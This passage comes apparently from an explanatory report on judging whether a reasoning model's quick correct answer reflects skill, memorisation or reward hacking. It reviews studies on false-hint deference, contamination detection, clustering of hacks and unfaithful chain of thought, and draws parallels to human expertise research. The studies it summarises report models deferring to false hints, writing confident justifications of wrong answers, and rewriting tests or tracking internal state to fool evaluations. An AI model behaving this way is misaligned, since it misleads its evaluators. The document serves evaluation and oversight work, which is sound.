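### Capable models also follow false hints

When given a wrong key, the tutor failed at least 169 problems that it had solved on its own. So a model that fails when given a false hint relied on the hint, but may still be able to solve the problem without it.

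Larger models do this too. Without training any model on a loophole, Linzmayer and Elhadad added a sentence endorsing a wrong option to 8,627 medical questions. When the sentence simply stated that this option was the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose it 49% of the time. The smaller R1-based model chose it 73% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 13%.

How far a model defers to a hint depends heavily on the hint's apparent source. For GPT-5.4, a bare answer from an authority raised the share choosing the endorsed option by 71 percentage points, compared with 53 for an answer with no particular source and only 4 for one from the patient. A tester might therefore judge the same model independent or deferential depending on whether the false hint was attributed to a patient or an expert. To avoid this, the false hint should copy the format and apparent source of the original. On the cube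 problem, that means putting "31." where "24." was, without adding a professor's opinion.

How much an incorrect hint lowers accuracy also depends on the task. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) compared correct hints, incorrect hints and no hints on two older models, using 100 problems from each collection. On a set of harder school problems, incorrect hints cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 68% to 45% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68% to 58%. On MATH-500, a public set of competition-style problems, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points and GPT-4o's rose by 1.

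Evaluators should compare how often a flagged model follows false hints with how often the same model did so before reinforcement learning. If the rates are equal, the model already deferred to hints, so its deference is weak evidence that training taught it to exploit them. If only the trained model follows false hints, training is the likely cause.

### An answer stored in the model

A model that has memorised the answer can pass all of these tests. If it has stored 24 as the answer to the cube problem, it can give 24 with the label removed or changed to 31, and a corrected verifier will accept it. Masking won't reveal the memorisation either, because the model doesn't need to get the answer from the prompt.

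In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, it never reproduced the missing text exactly and answered only 2% of the cut-off problems correctly. Mathematical skill can't explain this difference, because a model can't normally solve a problem without seeing all of it.

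Training can also strengthen this kind of recall. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a version of the same model whose MATH-500 scores had improved after training with rewards unrelated to sound reasoning. They traced the recall of stored answers to a group of middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons raised or lowered the model's performance on problems it had probably memorised. This is the closest equivalent to removing a hint when the hint is inside the model, but it requires access to the weights and a way to identify memorised problems. They treated problems as memorised if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, but some of those gains could have had other causes.

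For most testers, the practical alternative is to change the problem itself.

### Looking for a loophole nobody suspected

A tester can only remove a shortcut they have thought of. Suppose the tester deletes a "24." label that gives away the answer, but the model can also open a file containing the solution. The model still answers 24 quickly and appears to pass the test. When a model guesses, there is no hint to remove. For multiple-choice logic questions, Wang, Pham and colleagues instead asked GPT-5 to judge whether the model's reasoning was consistent with the correct solution.

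Wang and colleagues used clustering to look for an unknown loophole in the olympiad problems. They standardized the TRACE scores and split the responses into two groups with K-means, which places each score in the group with the nearest average. Another language model then compared samples from the two groups and identified the number at the start of the problem as the loophole. It failed to do so when the responses were grouped by the verdicts of a monitor that had read the reasoning, so the effort scores helped to find the loophole.

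But the researchers had partly disclosed the loophole to the language model by writing in its prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, where the planted answers were. The experiment shows that effort scores can sort responses well enough for a judge to confirm a suspected kind of loophole. It is weaker evidence that the judge could have found one without being told where to look.

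A low-effort group made up of easy problems would probably look much like one made up of reward hacks. K-means returns two groups whenever it's set to find two, whether or not there is a loophole. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) measured what share of its reasoning a model had to produce before its answer could be recovered, using MATH problems with no planted hints. A 32-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode needed 13% on average at the easiest level and 32% at the hardest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 22% and 48%. Splitting these responses by effort would tend to put more easy problems in one group and more hard ones in the other. Memorised problems would be grouped with the easy ones.

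Comparing models' actions instead of how early they can answer may avoid some of this confusion. *Hodoscope* (2026) looks for behaviour that is much more common in one set of runs than in another. In one experiment, it compared GPT-5's actions on ordinary software repairs with its actions on tasks that no honest solution could pass. It found separate clusters for changing the tests, adding code for special cases, and tracking internal state to fool the evaluation. The method needs a suitable comparison set, and it could miss a loophole present in both sets.

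Researchers can also cluster a model's internal representations. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) did this without labels for hacking, and some of the clusters corresponded to particular ways of cheating on programming tests, such as exiting the program early. A language model named the clusters, also without seeing labels. But the researchers used labelled responses afterwards to decide which clusters were associated with hacking.

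However the problems were clustered, the tester can remove a feature shared by a suspicious group and run the model again. For example, if the low-effort problems all have a number at the front, the tester can delete the numbers. If the model then needs much more reasoning or starts to fail, it was getting the answers from the numbers. If nothing changes, the problems may be easy or familiar, or they may share another loophole that the tester hasn't noticed. Success rates from other models can help identify the easy problems.

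## Changing the problem to separate skill from a memorised answer

A model that still immediately gives the answer 24 without the label may have a practised skill or may have memorised that problem, and running the same problem again can't show which. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people who practise a set of sums until the answers come instantly, so they test those people on sums outside the set.

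### A race between counting and remembering

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) proposed that people store a separate memory, called an instance, each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they start retrieving all the stored instances and calculating the answer afresh at the same time, and they use whichever answer comes first. Practice doesn't speed up the calculation, but it adds instances, and the more there are, the sooner the first one tends to be retrieved.

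For example, suppose one instance takes between 1 and 5 seconds to come to mind, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest of $N$ instances then takes $1 + 4/(N+1)$ seconds on average. That is 3 seconds for one instance, 2 for three and 1.5 for seven. If calculation always takes 2.5 seconds, memory will usually finish first after a few repetitions. In Logan's simulations, which used several settings, calculation finished first in 21% of races on average after 16 presentations.

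The theory predicts that response time falls along a power function,

$$T = a + bN^{-c},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the person has met the problem, $a$ is the fastest time they can reach, $b$ is how much they can improve, and $c$ is how quickly they do so. Psychologists had already found this shape so often that they called it the power law of practice.

Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count forward through the alphabet, and each extra step typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. The training set had 80 equations, built from ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5, and people saw each equation 72 times over 12 sessions. For true equations that add 2, the fitted curve falls from about 2.4 seconds at the first presentation to 1.4 at the tenth and 0.9 at the last.

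By the twelfth session, the extra time per step was close to zero, so adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2. In a thirteenth session, people worked with letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each step again added about 400 milliseconds. Over the first twelve sessions, they had learned the answers to 80 particular equations but had become little better at counting through the alphabet.

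### Racing or switching

The equations that added 5 did not fit the theory well. People's times followed one curve until about the 24th presentation, then began to fall faster. Several people said they had set out to memorise these equations because they were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task himself, used his own initials to remember G + 5 = L.

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, argued that such breaks are normal because people either calculate or retrieve the answer on each attempt, and practice makes retrieval more likely. The power law should then hold for each method separately but fail when the two are averaged.

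The experiment used an invented operation. To work out 4 # 17, people subtracted 4 from 17, added 1 and added the result to 17, which gives 31. Eighteen people practised 12 such problems 90 times each, and after a third of the trials they reported how they had got the answer. By about the 60th round, they were nearly always remembering it. For 41% of the problems, people never reported calculating again after they first reported remembering the answer. The overall times departed from the power law, but the times for calculating and for remembering each followed it closely.

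This evidence favours switching, but not decisively. Both theories accounted for 94% of the variation in the data, but Rickard's used nine adjustable numbers and the race used five. The case for switching rests mainly on the shape of the curves. Compton and Logan had also asked people for their methods in a 1991 study of alphabet arithmetic, and people reported remembering more often as they practised, which could result from either a race or switching.

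The theories agree that practice on a fixed set of problems can replace calculation with retrieval, though the person may still be able to calculate. The children Siegler studied also kept both methods available, and retrieved an answer only if it met their confidence criterion.

### Two marks of a memorised item

The alphabet experiment suggests two signs that an answer came from memory of the specific problem. Response time no longer depends on how many steps the problem needs, and the improvement does not transfer to new problems of the same kind.

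The first sign is weaker on its own, because a skilled solver can show the same flat profile on easy problems. Transfer is a more direct test, and Rickard's results show how narrow item memory can be. After practice, people made errors on 2% of the problems they had practised and 28% of new ones. They also made errors on 25% of reversed problems, such as finding the missing number in 4 # __ = 31 after learning that 4 # 17 = 31.

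But someone who fails to transfer a method to new problems may once have had it. In their first session, the same people made errors on only 11% of problems, all of them new, so they were better at calculating before they learned the answers. Perhaps they were later out of practice, or perhaps some of the new problems looked familiar enough to bring a wrong answer to mind.

Another participant almost never reported retrieving an answer from memory. He was among the fastest of the 19 at the start and the slowest by the end, but he still got faster throughout the five sessions. The simplest version of instance theory cannot explain his improvement because it assumes that calculation time stays fixed. Practice can therefore speed up the calculation itself, so a falling response time alone doesn't show that a person has switched to memory.

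A tester could compare how many tokens a language model writes before a forced answer is correct, on the original problem and on new versions of it. This proposal, too, is carried over from human experiments. Researchers have tested models on unfinished, newly generated and altered problems, but have mostly measured accuracy.

### Questions with the end cut off

In the test with cut-off questions described earlier, Wu and colleagues also varied the length of the cut and compared several models. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. It then worked through a solution and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, invented a different question about divisors.

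The solution that followed the recalled question was coherent and complete. Someone who read only the solution would have taken it for ordinary mathematical work.

The table shows results on the 500 problems of MATH-500. "Completes" means the model reproduced the missing text exactly, and "answers" means its continuation contained the correct answer to the original question.

| Share of question shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers | Llama 3.1 8B completes | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers |
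|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 72.2% | – | 43.6% |
| 80% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 17.8% | 24.8% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 7.4% |

The last column uses the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions, which is a fairer comparison than the base version. The base version answered only 1.6% of the complete questions in this setting, so its failure on incomplete ones is not evidence about memory. Given 40% of each question, the instruction-trained version kept about a sixth of its accuracy on complete questions, while Qwen kept more than half.

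Llama's 24.8% also shows why a right answer to a cut question is weak evidence of memorisation when most of the question remains. The missing last fifth may add little, or the model may guess it. Reproducing 60% of a question word for word is much harder to explain without memorisation.

Comparing two years of the same competition separates memory from skill more clearly. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year across two papers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 13.3% of the 2024 problems and 16.7% of the 2025 problems when it saw them in full. With only 60% of each question, it still solved 13.3% of the 2024 problems but none from 2025. Its 2024 score was the same with only 40% of the text. These percentages represent only four or five problems, but the pattern matches the larger one on MATH-500. The model had some skill at contest problems and also remembered some of the older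 ones.

### When the cut-off test misses memory

A model that fails to complete a question may still remember it. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests without a chat template, the markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. With the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on questions cut off at 60% of their length dropped from 53.6% to 20.2%. A tester who can reach a model only through a chat service may therefore see much less evidence of memorisation than the model's developer could.

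Later training has a similar effect. Qwen3-14B and its base model both solved 74.0% of the complete MATH-500 questions. Given only the first 60% of each question, the base model completed 43.6% of them exactly and Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. The finished model may have forgotten the wording, or it may be less likely to continue a user's sentence. Either way, it could still have retained the answers.

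Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained models on benchmark questions, then tried ten methods for detecting whether a model has seen particular questions. Many of these methods rely on a model assigning higher probability to text it has seen. Some worked fairly well just after the models had learned from worked solutions to the questions. A short period of reinforcement learning then made all ten methods less accurate, although the models kept their inflated scores. When the researchers instead trained an advanced reasoning model on the questions and solutions as its last stage, most methods did about as well as chance.

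In that last case, the models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen. This undermines a test based on confidence, but it also makes the word "memorised" harder to apply, because worked solutions can teach a method as well as an answer. When someone is judging a flagged response, whether the model can solve similar questions often matters more than whether it has seen this one.

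### New problems and altered ones

One way to find out is to generate problems that nobody has published. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps made from random numbers and operations. With the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models became less accurate as the number of steps grew. We would expect this pattern from calculation, and it resembles the beginners' times in alphabet arithmetic.

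They also used these problems to study why reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500 even when a coin flip decided each reward. On RandomCalculation, accurate rewards improved the model's performance, but coin-flip rewards did not do so reliably. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model recall MATH-500 answers it had already memorised.

Their explanation depends on how the training procedure limits changes to a token's probability, which can move freely between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel out on average inside those limits, and outside them the procedure pushes the probability back. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only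 be corrected upward. Tokens that were already likely, such as those in a memorised answer, therefore tend to become even more likely.

If this is right, training could make a model answer earlier by strengthening its memory, without the model exploiting any loophole, and TRACE would measure the same drop in effort. The experiment doesn't completely isolate memory, though, because long arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in other ways besides being new. Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the chat format, since the untrained model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it.

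Altering a known problem keeps more of it constant. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) does this to GSM8K, the collection of school word problems used in the tutor study. Its version, GSM8K+, keeps the story and the order of the steps but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the prompt explains the new definitions. For instance, if $a + b$ now means $2a + b$, adding 3 apples and 4 apples gives 10, so a model that recalls the original answer of 7 will be wrong.

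Before using the problems, they checked several models for signs of memorisation. They added other examples from the same collection to the prompt and counted how often this made a question's text less probable, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised it. For Qwen3-4B, this happened on 45.9% of questions from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, on 28.2% from GSM8K, and on none from GSM8K+. It also happened on 14.9% of MATH questions for an older model whose training data predates MATH, so some of these signs must be false alarms.

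GSM8K+ was hard for all the models. Even after training designed for such problems, Qwen3-4B solved only 44% of them. We can't use that score to measure how much the model had memorised, because the new operations make the task harder for anyone. A pupil who knows that two groups of apples call for addition could still make mistakes when addition means something else.

An immediate correct answer does not show that a model has memorised it. In the same study, Qwen3-4B was trained to give only the final answer and still got 49% on iGSM, a collection of generated problems that showed no sign of memorisation. It also got 43% of MATH problems right and none of the GSM8K+ problems, a gap that looks like memorisation of MATH when the iGSM result is left out.

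### Changing the cube

A tester can begin on the cube problem by cutting the question off before it specifies which triangles to count. It could naturally end in several ways, for example by asking for all 56 triangles formed by the cube's vertices, only the 48 right-angled ones, or only the 8 equilateral ones. If a model repeatedly supplies the condition about unequal sides and answers 24, the problem was probably in its training data. If it doesn't, the results from Qwen3 show that it may still have memorised the problem, so the tester should then change the problem.

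A useful change keeps the method the same but changes the answer. Making the edges 5 centimetres long or naming the vertices leaves the answer at 24, so a memorised answer still works.

The method for the cube joined each space diagonal to each of the other vertices. If the tester forbids triangles that use one particular vertex, 3 of the 4 space diagonals remain, and each can be joined to 5 other vertices, so the answer is 3 × 5 = 15. Forbidding two opposite vertices still removes only one diagonal but leaves 4 other vertices for each of the rest, so the answer is 3 × 4 = 12. A model that knows why the original answer is 24 needs very little extra work to find these answers.

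Stretching the cube is a bigger change than it looks. Take a box with a square base of side 1 and a height of 2. Its vertices can be 1, √2, 2, √5 or √6 apart, and its 56 triangles fall into three groups:

- **Triangles with a space diagonal.** There are 4 × 6 = 24, as in the cube. The diagonal has length √6, and the other two sides are either 1 and √5 or 2 and √2. All 24 have three unequal sides.
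- **Triangles within a face.** Each of the 6 faces contains 4. The 8 triangles in the top and bottom squares have sides 1, 1 and √2, so they don't count. The 16 in the four side faces have sides 1, 2 and √5, so they do.
- **Triangles made of three face diagonals.** There are 8, with sides √2, √5 and √5. None of them counts.

The total is 24 + 16 = 40. In the cube, only the first group counted, so counting by space diagonals was enough. For the box, a solver has to notice that the side faces also contribute triangles.

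| Version of the problem | Answer | What the solver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with longer edges | 24 | Nothing new |
| Cube without one vertex | 15 | Use the same method with fewer diagonals and vertices |
| Cube without two opposite vertices | 12 | Use the same method with fewer diagonals and vertices |
| Box twice as high as it is wide | 40 | Add the triangles in the side faces |
| Box with edges 1, 2 and 3 | 56 | See that all seven distances differ, so every triangle counts |

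### Reading the results

Three models might all answer 24 immediately when the label is gone. The first also answers 15 and 12 immediately in most runs, so it has a practised skill, whether or not it has seen the cube problem before. The second answers 24 to both new versions, even with full reasoning. It seems to remember the item and shows no sign of knowing the method.

The third model answers 15 and 12 correctly but needs about 400 tokens each time. It can solve the problem, but it probably didn't solve the original in the same way, much as people went back to counting when they met new letters. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check how much harder the new versions are, for example by making similar changes to a freshly written problem that the model can't have memorised. If forbidding a vertex adds 50 tokens on the fresh problem and 400 on the original, the model probably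 memorised the original answer. If it adds about 400 on both, the change itself explains the extra effort.

A model can also wrongly answer 24 on an altered problem because it misread the problem as the familiar one. People made a similar mistake in the feeling-of-knowing experiments when the operation changed. A tester can check for this by pointing out the change, for example by asking the model to list the permitted vertices first. If the model then answers 15, it had the method but had misread the problem.

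An answer of 24 is harder to interpret on the box problem because it is a natural mistake. A model that remembers the cube's answer would give it, and so would a model that understands the cube method but forgets the side faces. The cube without one vertex can distinguish these models, since the first would probably answer 24 again and the second would answer 15. Answering 40 on the box problem is good evidence of skill, provided that the model hasn't memorised that problem as well.

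The further a change moves from the original method, the less a failure suggests that the model memorised its answer. Chess masters lose most of their memory advantage on scrambled positions, but they can still play chess. A model that succeeds with one vertex removed but fails on the box has reached the limit of its method, and that failure is no reason to think it remembered the first answer.

Even testing with small changes requires some knowledge of what the model was trained on. Logan pointed out that comparing practised and unpractised problems can reveal item memory only if the investigator knows which problems the person has practised, which is often hard to find out outside a laboratory. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a tester should write several new versions, keep them private, and avoid any that are likely to appear in a textbook. The box with a square base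 is a more obvious exercise than the cube with a missing vertex, so a model is more likely to have been trained on it.

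## Testing whether a quick answer rests on understanding

New versions of a problem test only a model's answers, and a model can get several of them right by a wrong method. On the cube problem, suppose a model mistakenly counts the right-angled triangles with two equal sides. There are 4 in each of the 6 faces, so it answers 24, which is correct. If the tester forbids one vertex, three faces keep all 4 of their triangles and the other three keep 1 each, so the model answers 15, which is also correct. The mistake shows only when the tester forbids two opposite vertices. Each face then keeps 1 triangle, and the model answers 6 instead of 12. Asking the model to explain its first answer would probably have exposed the mistake sooner.

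Human experts also answer quickly and often leave out their reasons, so psychologists have had to work out what those answers are based on. Much of their evidence comes from chess.

### What chess players see in a few seconds

In 1944, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed four chess players positions from little-known master games for 2 to 15 seconds each and asked them to reconstruct each position from memory. Players gained a point for each correctly placed piece and lost points for errors. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) reports average scores over 14 positions of 93% for the grandmaster Max Euwe, 91% for de Groot himself, who was a weak master, 70% for the 1942 champion of Utrecht, and 53% for a weaker player.

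The masters remembered how the pieces related to each other, sometimes better than the pieces themselves. Euwe saw one position of 22 pieces for five seconds and placed all 22, but he worked out one of them afterwards. He knew that the black king was completely shut in, so a certain square had to be occupied, and he concluded that the piece there was a knight. In another position, the experimenter had put down a pawn where a bishop belonged. De Groot, the player that time, said that Black must have another bishop and ruled out squares for it based on what the other pieces could do.

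Chess grandmasters chose much better moves than expert players while calculating about as far ahead. When five grandmasters and five experts thought aloud about the same position, the deepest line each player examined averaged 6.8 single moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. Four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They showed each player real positions for five seconds, and added a control in which the same pieces stood on random squares. From real middle games with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

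### Chunks

Chase and Simon proposed that strong players see groups of pieces, called chunks, where beginners see single pieces. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 or more. The players' timing gave some support for this. They put down several related pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more before starting the next group. A later study, *Expert Chess Memory*, confirmed the two-second boundary but found that its masters used much larger chunks, so it added larger stored structures, called templates, to the theory.

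Chess masters don't seem to recall positions by memorising whole games. Chase and Simon's master recognised four of nine new positions and placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those four, only slightly more than the 79% on the other five. De Groot also found that players rarely recalled a particular game. Masters don't have unusually good memories in general either, since their advantage nearly disappears on random boards.

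Masters keep a small advantage on random boards, though. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, recalled about one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one. They attribute the advantage on random boards to a few familiar patterns that turn up by chance, since masters know more patterns. A program that had learned chunks from real games showed the same effect in simulations.

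The effect also appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts remembered scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In some of these, programmers read programs with the lines in random order. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results.

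A chunk is somewhere between a recalled fact and a memorised item, because it is a stored pattern that also helps with positions the player has never seen. Chunks are specific to the layout of the pieces. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* estimates that masters store some 50,000 chunks, and reports that they remember a position less well in mirror image, even though every relation between the pieces is the same. So a skilled person can slow down when only the layout changes. If language models store patterns in a similar way, a model may still understand a problem even if it needs more reasoning after a tester renames or rearranges it.

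### How much skill survives when time is short

If chess experts rely mainly on recognising patterns, they should still play well with little time to think. In blitz chess, each player has about five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

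Other evidence is less favourable to fast play. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that differences in skill predicted the winner less well as time limits got tighter, both in games on an internet server and in world championship matches. They conclude that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. They also question the claim in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that Garry Kasparov's playing strength was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once. The loss was about 100 rating points, enough to take him from first in the world to around tenth.

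Both findings can be true, because a correlation measures whether the players stay in the same order, not how far apart they are. Suppose one player is rated 400 points above another. The Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91 per game, counting a draw as half. If blitz halved every gap, the ratings would still correlate perfectly with blitz strength, but the stronger player's expected score would fall to 0.76.

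A skilled model that is forced to answer immediately should keep much of its accuracy but lose some, a little like a strong chess player in blitz. Suppose it solves a problem in 19 of 20 runs with full reasoning and in 12 of 20 when it must answer immediately. The 8 failures are not a reason to think its quick answers came from a loophole.

### When a familiar pattern hides a better answer

An expert can correctly recognise a familiar pattern and still give a quick answer that is wrong, because the first idea that comes to mind, one that has worked before, stops them from thinking of other ideas. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

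*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* describes experiments that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet first reported in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008). The researchers asked chess players to find the shortest route to checkmate in a position with two solutions. One was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence that took five moves, and the other was a less familiar sequence that took three. In a second version, the researchers moved one piece so that only the shorter solution worked.

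| Players | Found the shorter mate when both worked | Found it when only that one worked |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | Not tested | 0% |

When the familiar solution, a smothered mate, was available, International Masters did about as well as players rated 600 points lower did without it. Finding the smothered mate didn't make these players incompetent, since it wins the game, but it didn't answer the question they had been asked.

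The players also misdescribed what they were doing. After finding the smothered mate, they said they were looking for a shorter solution, but recordings of Candidate Masters' eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one. They presumably believed what they said, so an honest expert's report can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was also wrong.

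Experts are better at noticing that a familiar idea fails than that a better one exists. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a 2013 study by Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold with 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar manoeuvre was a clear blunder, all the experts found the alternative.

One proposed retest, adapted from the second version of the chess problem, removes a question's familiar appearance. If a model answers 24 for the box that is twice as high as it is wide, where the right answer is 40, the tester could list the coordinates of the eight corners, without mentioning a box, and ask the same question. If the model now answers 40, the resemblance to the cube had probably misled it. If it still answers 24, it may not know how to count these triangles. Some slowing on the retest would be normal. In the chess experiments, players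 who had already seen the two-solution version took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the second version, while a comparable group who had not seen the two-solution version took 37 seconds.

### Asking for the missing steps

Experts also leave out steps when they explain themselves. The psychologists Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen gave medical students and experienced doctors descriptions of patients. The doctors made better diagnoses, but they often recalled less of a case than advanced students did and explained it in less biological detail. Schmidt and Boshuizen argue that, with practice, doctors come to treat a long chain of causes as a single clinical idea, but can still spell out the chain when a case requires it.

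Short explanations are therefore normal for experts, and a tester learns more by seeing whether the model can supply the missing detail when asked. For a flagged response, the tester would remove the loophole, ask the model for the specific steps it skipped, and have a person, a program or another model check them.

For the cube problem, a response that says only "4 space diagonals times 6 vertices" doesn't explain why each triangle must contain a space diagonal, why all six remaining vertices work, or why the method never counts a triangle twice. A good answer would explain the last point by saying that each vertex has only one opposite vertex, so two space diagonals can't be sides of the same triangle.

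A model that had counted triangles in the faces might explain its answer as "6 faces with 4 triangles each". That explanation reads just as well and reaches the same number, but a checker who looks at one of the triangles will see that its sides are 1, 1 and √2, so it should not have been counted.

Passing this test shows that a model can justify the answer now, but not where the flagged answer came from, because a capable model can copy 24 from a label and work out a sound proof afterwards. Knowing the answer also makes a justification easier to invent. Shen and colleagues' tutor wrote 272 explanations that ended in the false number on its answer key. A useful control is to ask the model to explain why the answer is 31. If it derives 31 just as fluently, its fluency about 24 is not evidence of understanding, and only the checking matters. If it objects that the answer is 24, its explanations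 deserve a little more trust.

This whole procedure is a proposal for judging a flagged response, but researchers have tried its most important part, checking the steps behind a model's correct answers.

### Right answers with holes in the proof

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases where a model answered a hard mathematics problem correctly but its written reasoning didn't justify the answer. The researchers used 215 problems from the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, and left out those with answers that are easy to guess, such as yes or no. Six models, including three reasoning models, attempted the problems. The researchers kept only the correct answers, had a language model pick out the steps each answer depended on, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer eight yes-or-no questions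 about each step. They then reviewed every flagged response by hand.

One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. The answer is $n = 1$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, tried a single set of values for $n = 2$, saw that it failed, and announced that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The response contained no such examination.

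The missing steps are short. If $n$ is 3 or more, the equation forces $b$, then $a$, then $c$ to be even. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, which can be halved again, but no positive integer can be halved forever. For $n = 2$, a similar argument works with division by 3. A tester who asked the model to rule out $n = 2$ would quickly learn whether it could supply the missing steps.

The team also found the shortcuts on problems from the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, and confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases by hand. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the shortcuts. A model can apparently find the right answer by trying a few small cases and generalizing from the pattern. This is closer to an educated guess than to retrieval or use of a leaked answer, but a detector such as TRACE could flag it in the same way as those.

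When the strongest models judged their own steps in a separate conversation, they called the same steps illogical. So a model may be able to recognise a gap in its reasoning that it ignored while solving the problem, and a tester can ask it to check the work without saying whose it is. When the team had models retry the problems with confirmed shortcuts, a shortcut appeared in 65% of the attempts, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so some problems seem more likely than others to lead to shortcuts.

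Reasoning models took these shortcuts less often than ordinary models, by about 17 percentage points. All six models are old, and current ones are far better at mathematics, so the rates are weak evidence about a model released this year. The team treats even the original rates as a lower bound. They conclude that written reasoning is better for finding unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. This seems right for explanations given on request too, because a false step counts against an explanation, but a model may produce a smooth explanation just because it writes well.

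### Does the reasoning matter, and can anyone check it?

A model's explanation may be correct without having influenced its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured correctness and influence separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, while training small models with rewards for correct final answers.

The first measure, causal importance, is a form of early answering that they compare to TRACE. They cut the reasoning after each token and compared the probability $p_k$ that the model gave its final answer at that point with the probability $p_T$ that it gave after the full text:

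$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 when two probabilities are equal to about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when one is 0 and the other is 1. A model certain of its answer from the start scores 0. A model that assigns its final answer zero probability for the first 60% of the reasoning, and is certain after that, scores 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.42. Low causal importance therefore corresponds to a high TRACE score.

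The second measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could get the answer from the text. The team deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If the model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Yu and colleagues point out that this test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. Failing it is therefore stronger evidence that the text is too vague to check.

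When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 40 kinds of generated puzzle, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18. On a task of making a series of changes to a grid of numbers, for example, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The model had mostly learned to do such puzzles without writing out its reasoning. On the puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did slightly better when trained to answer directly than with reasoning. On puzzles where either measure stayed high, it did 18 percentage points better when trained with reasoning. Nobody had planted a loophole in these puzzles, so these look like more early answers that a detector would flag but that may well be honest.

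The two measures can combine in four ways:

| | A checker can get the answer from the text | A checker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The text affects the answer** | Ordinary written working | Notes that only the model can use |
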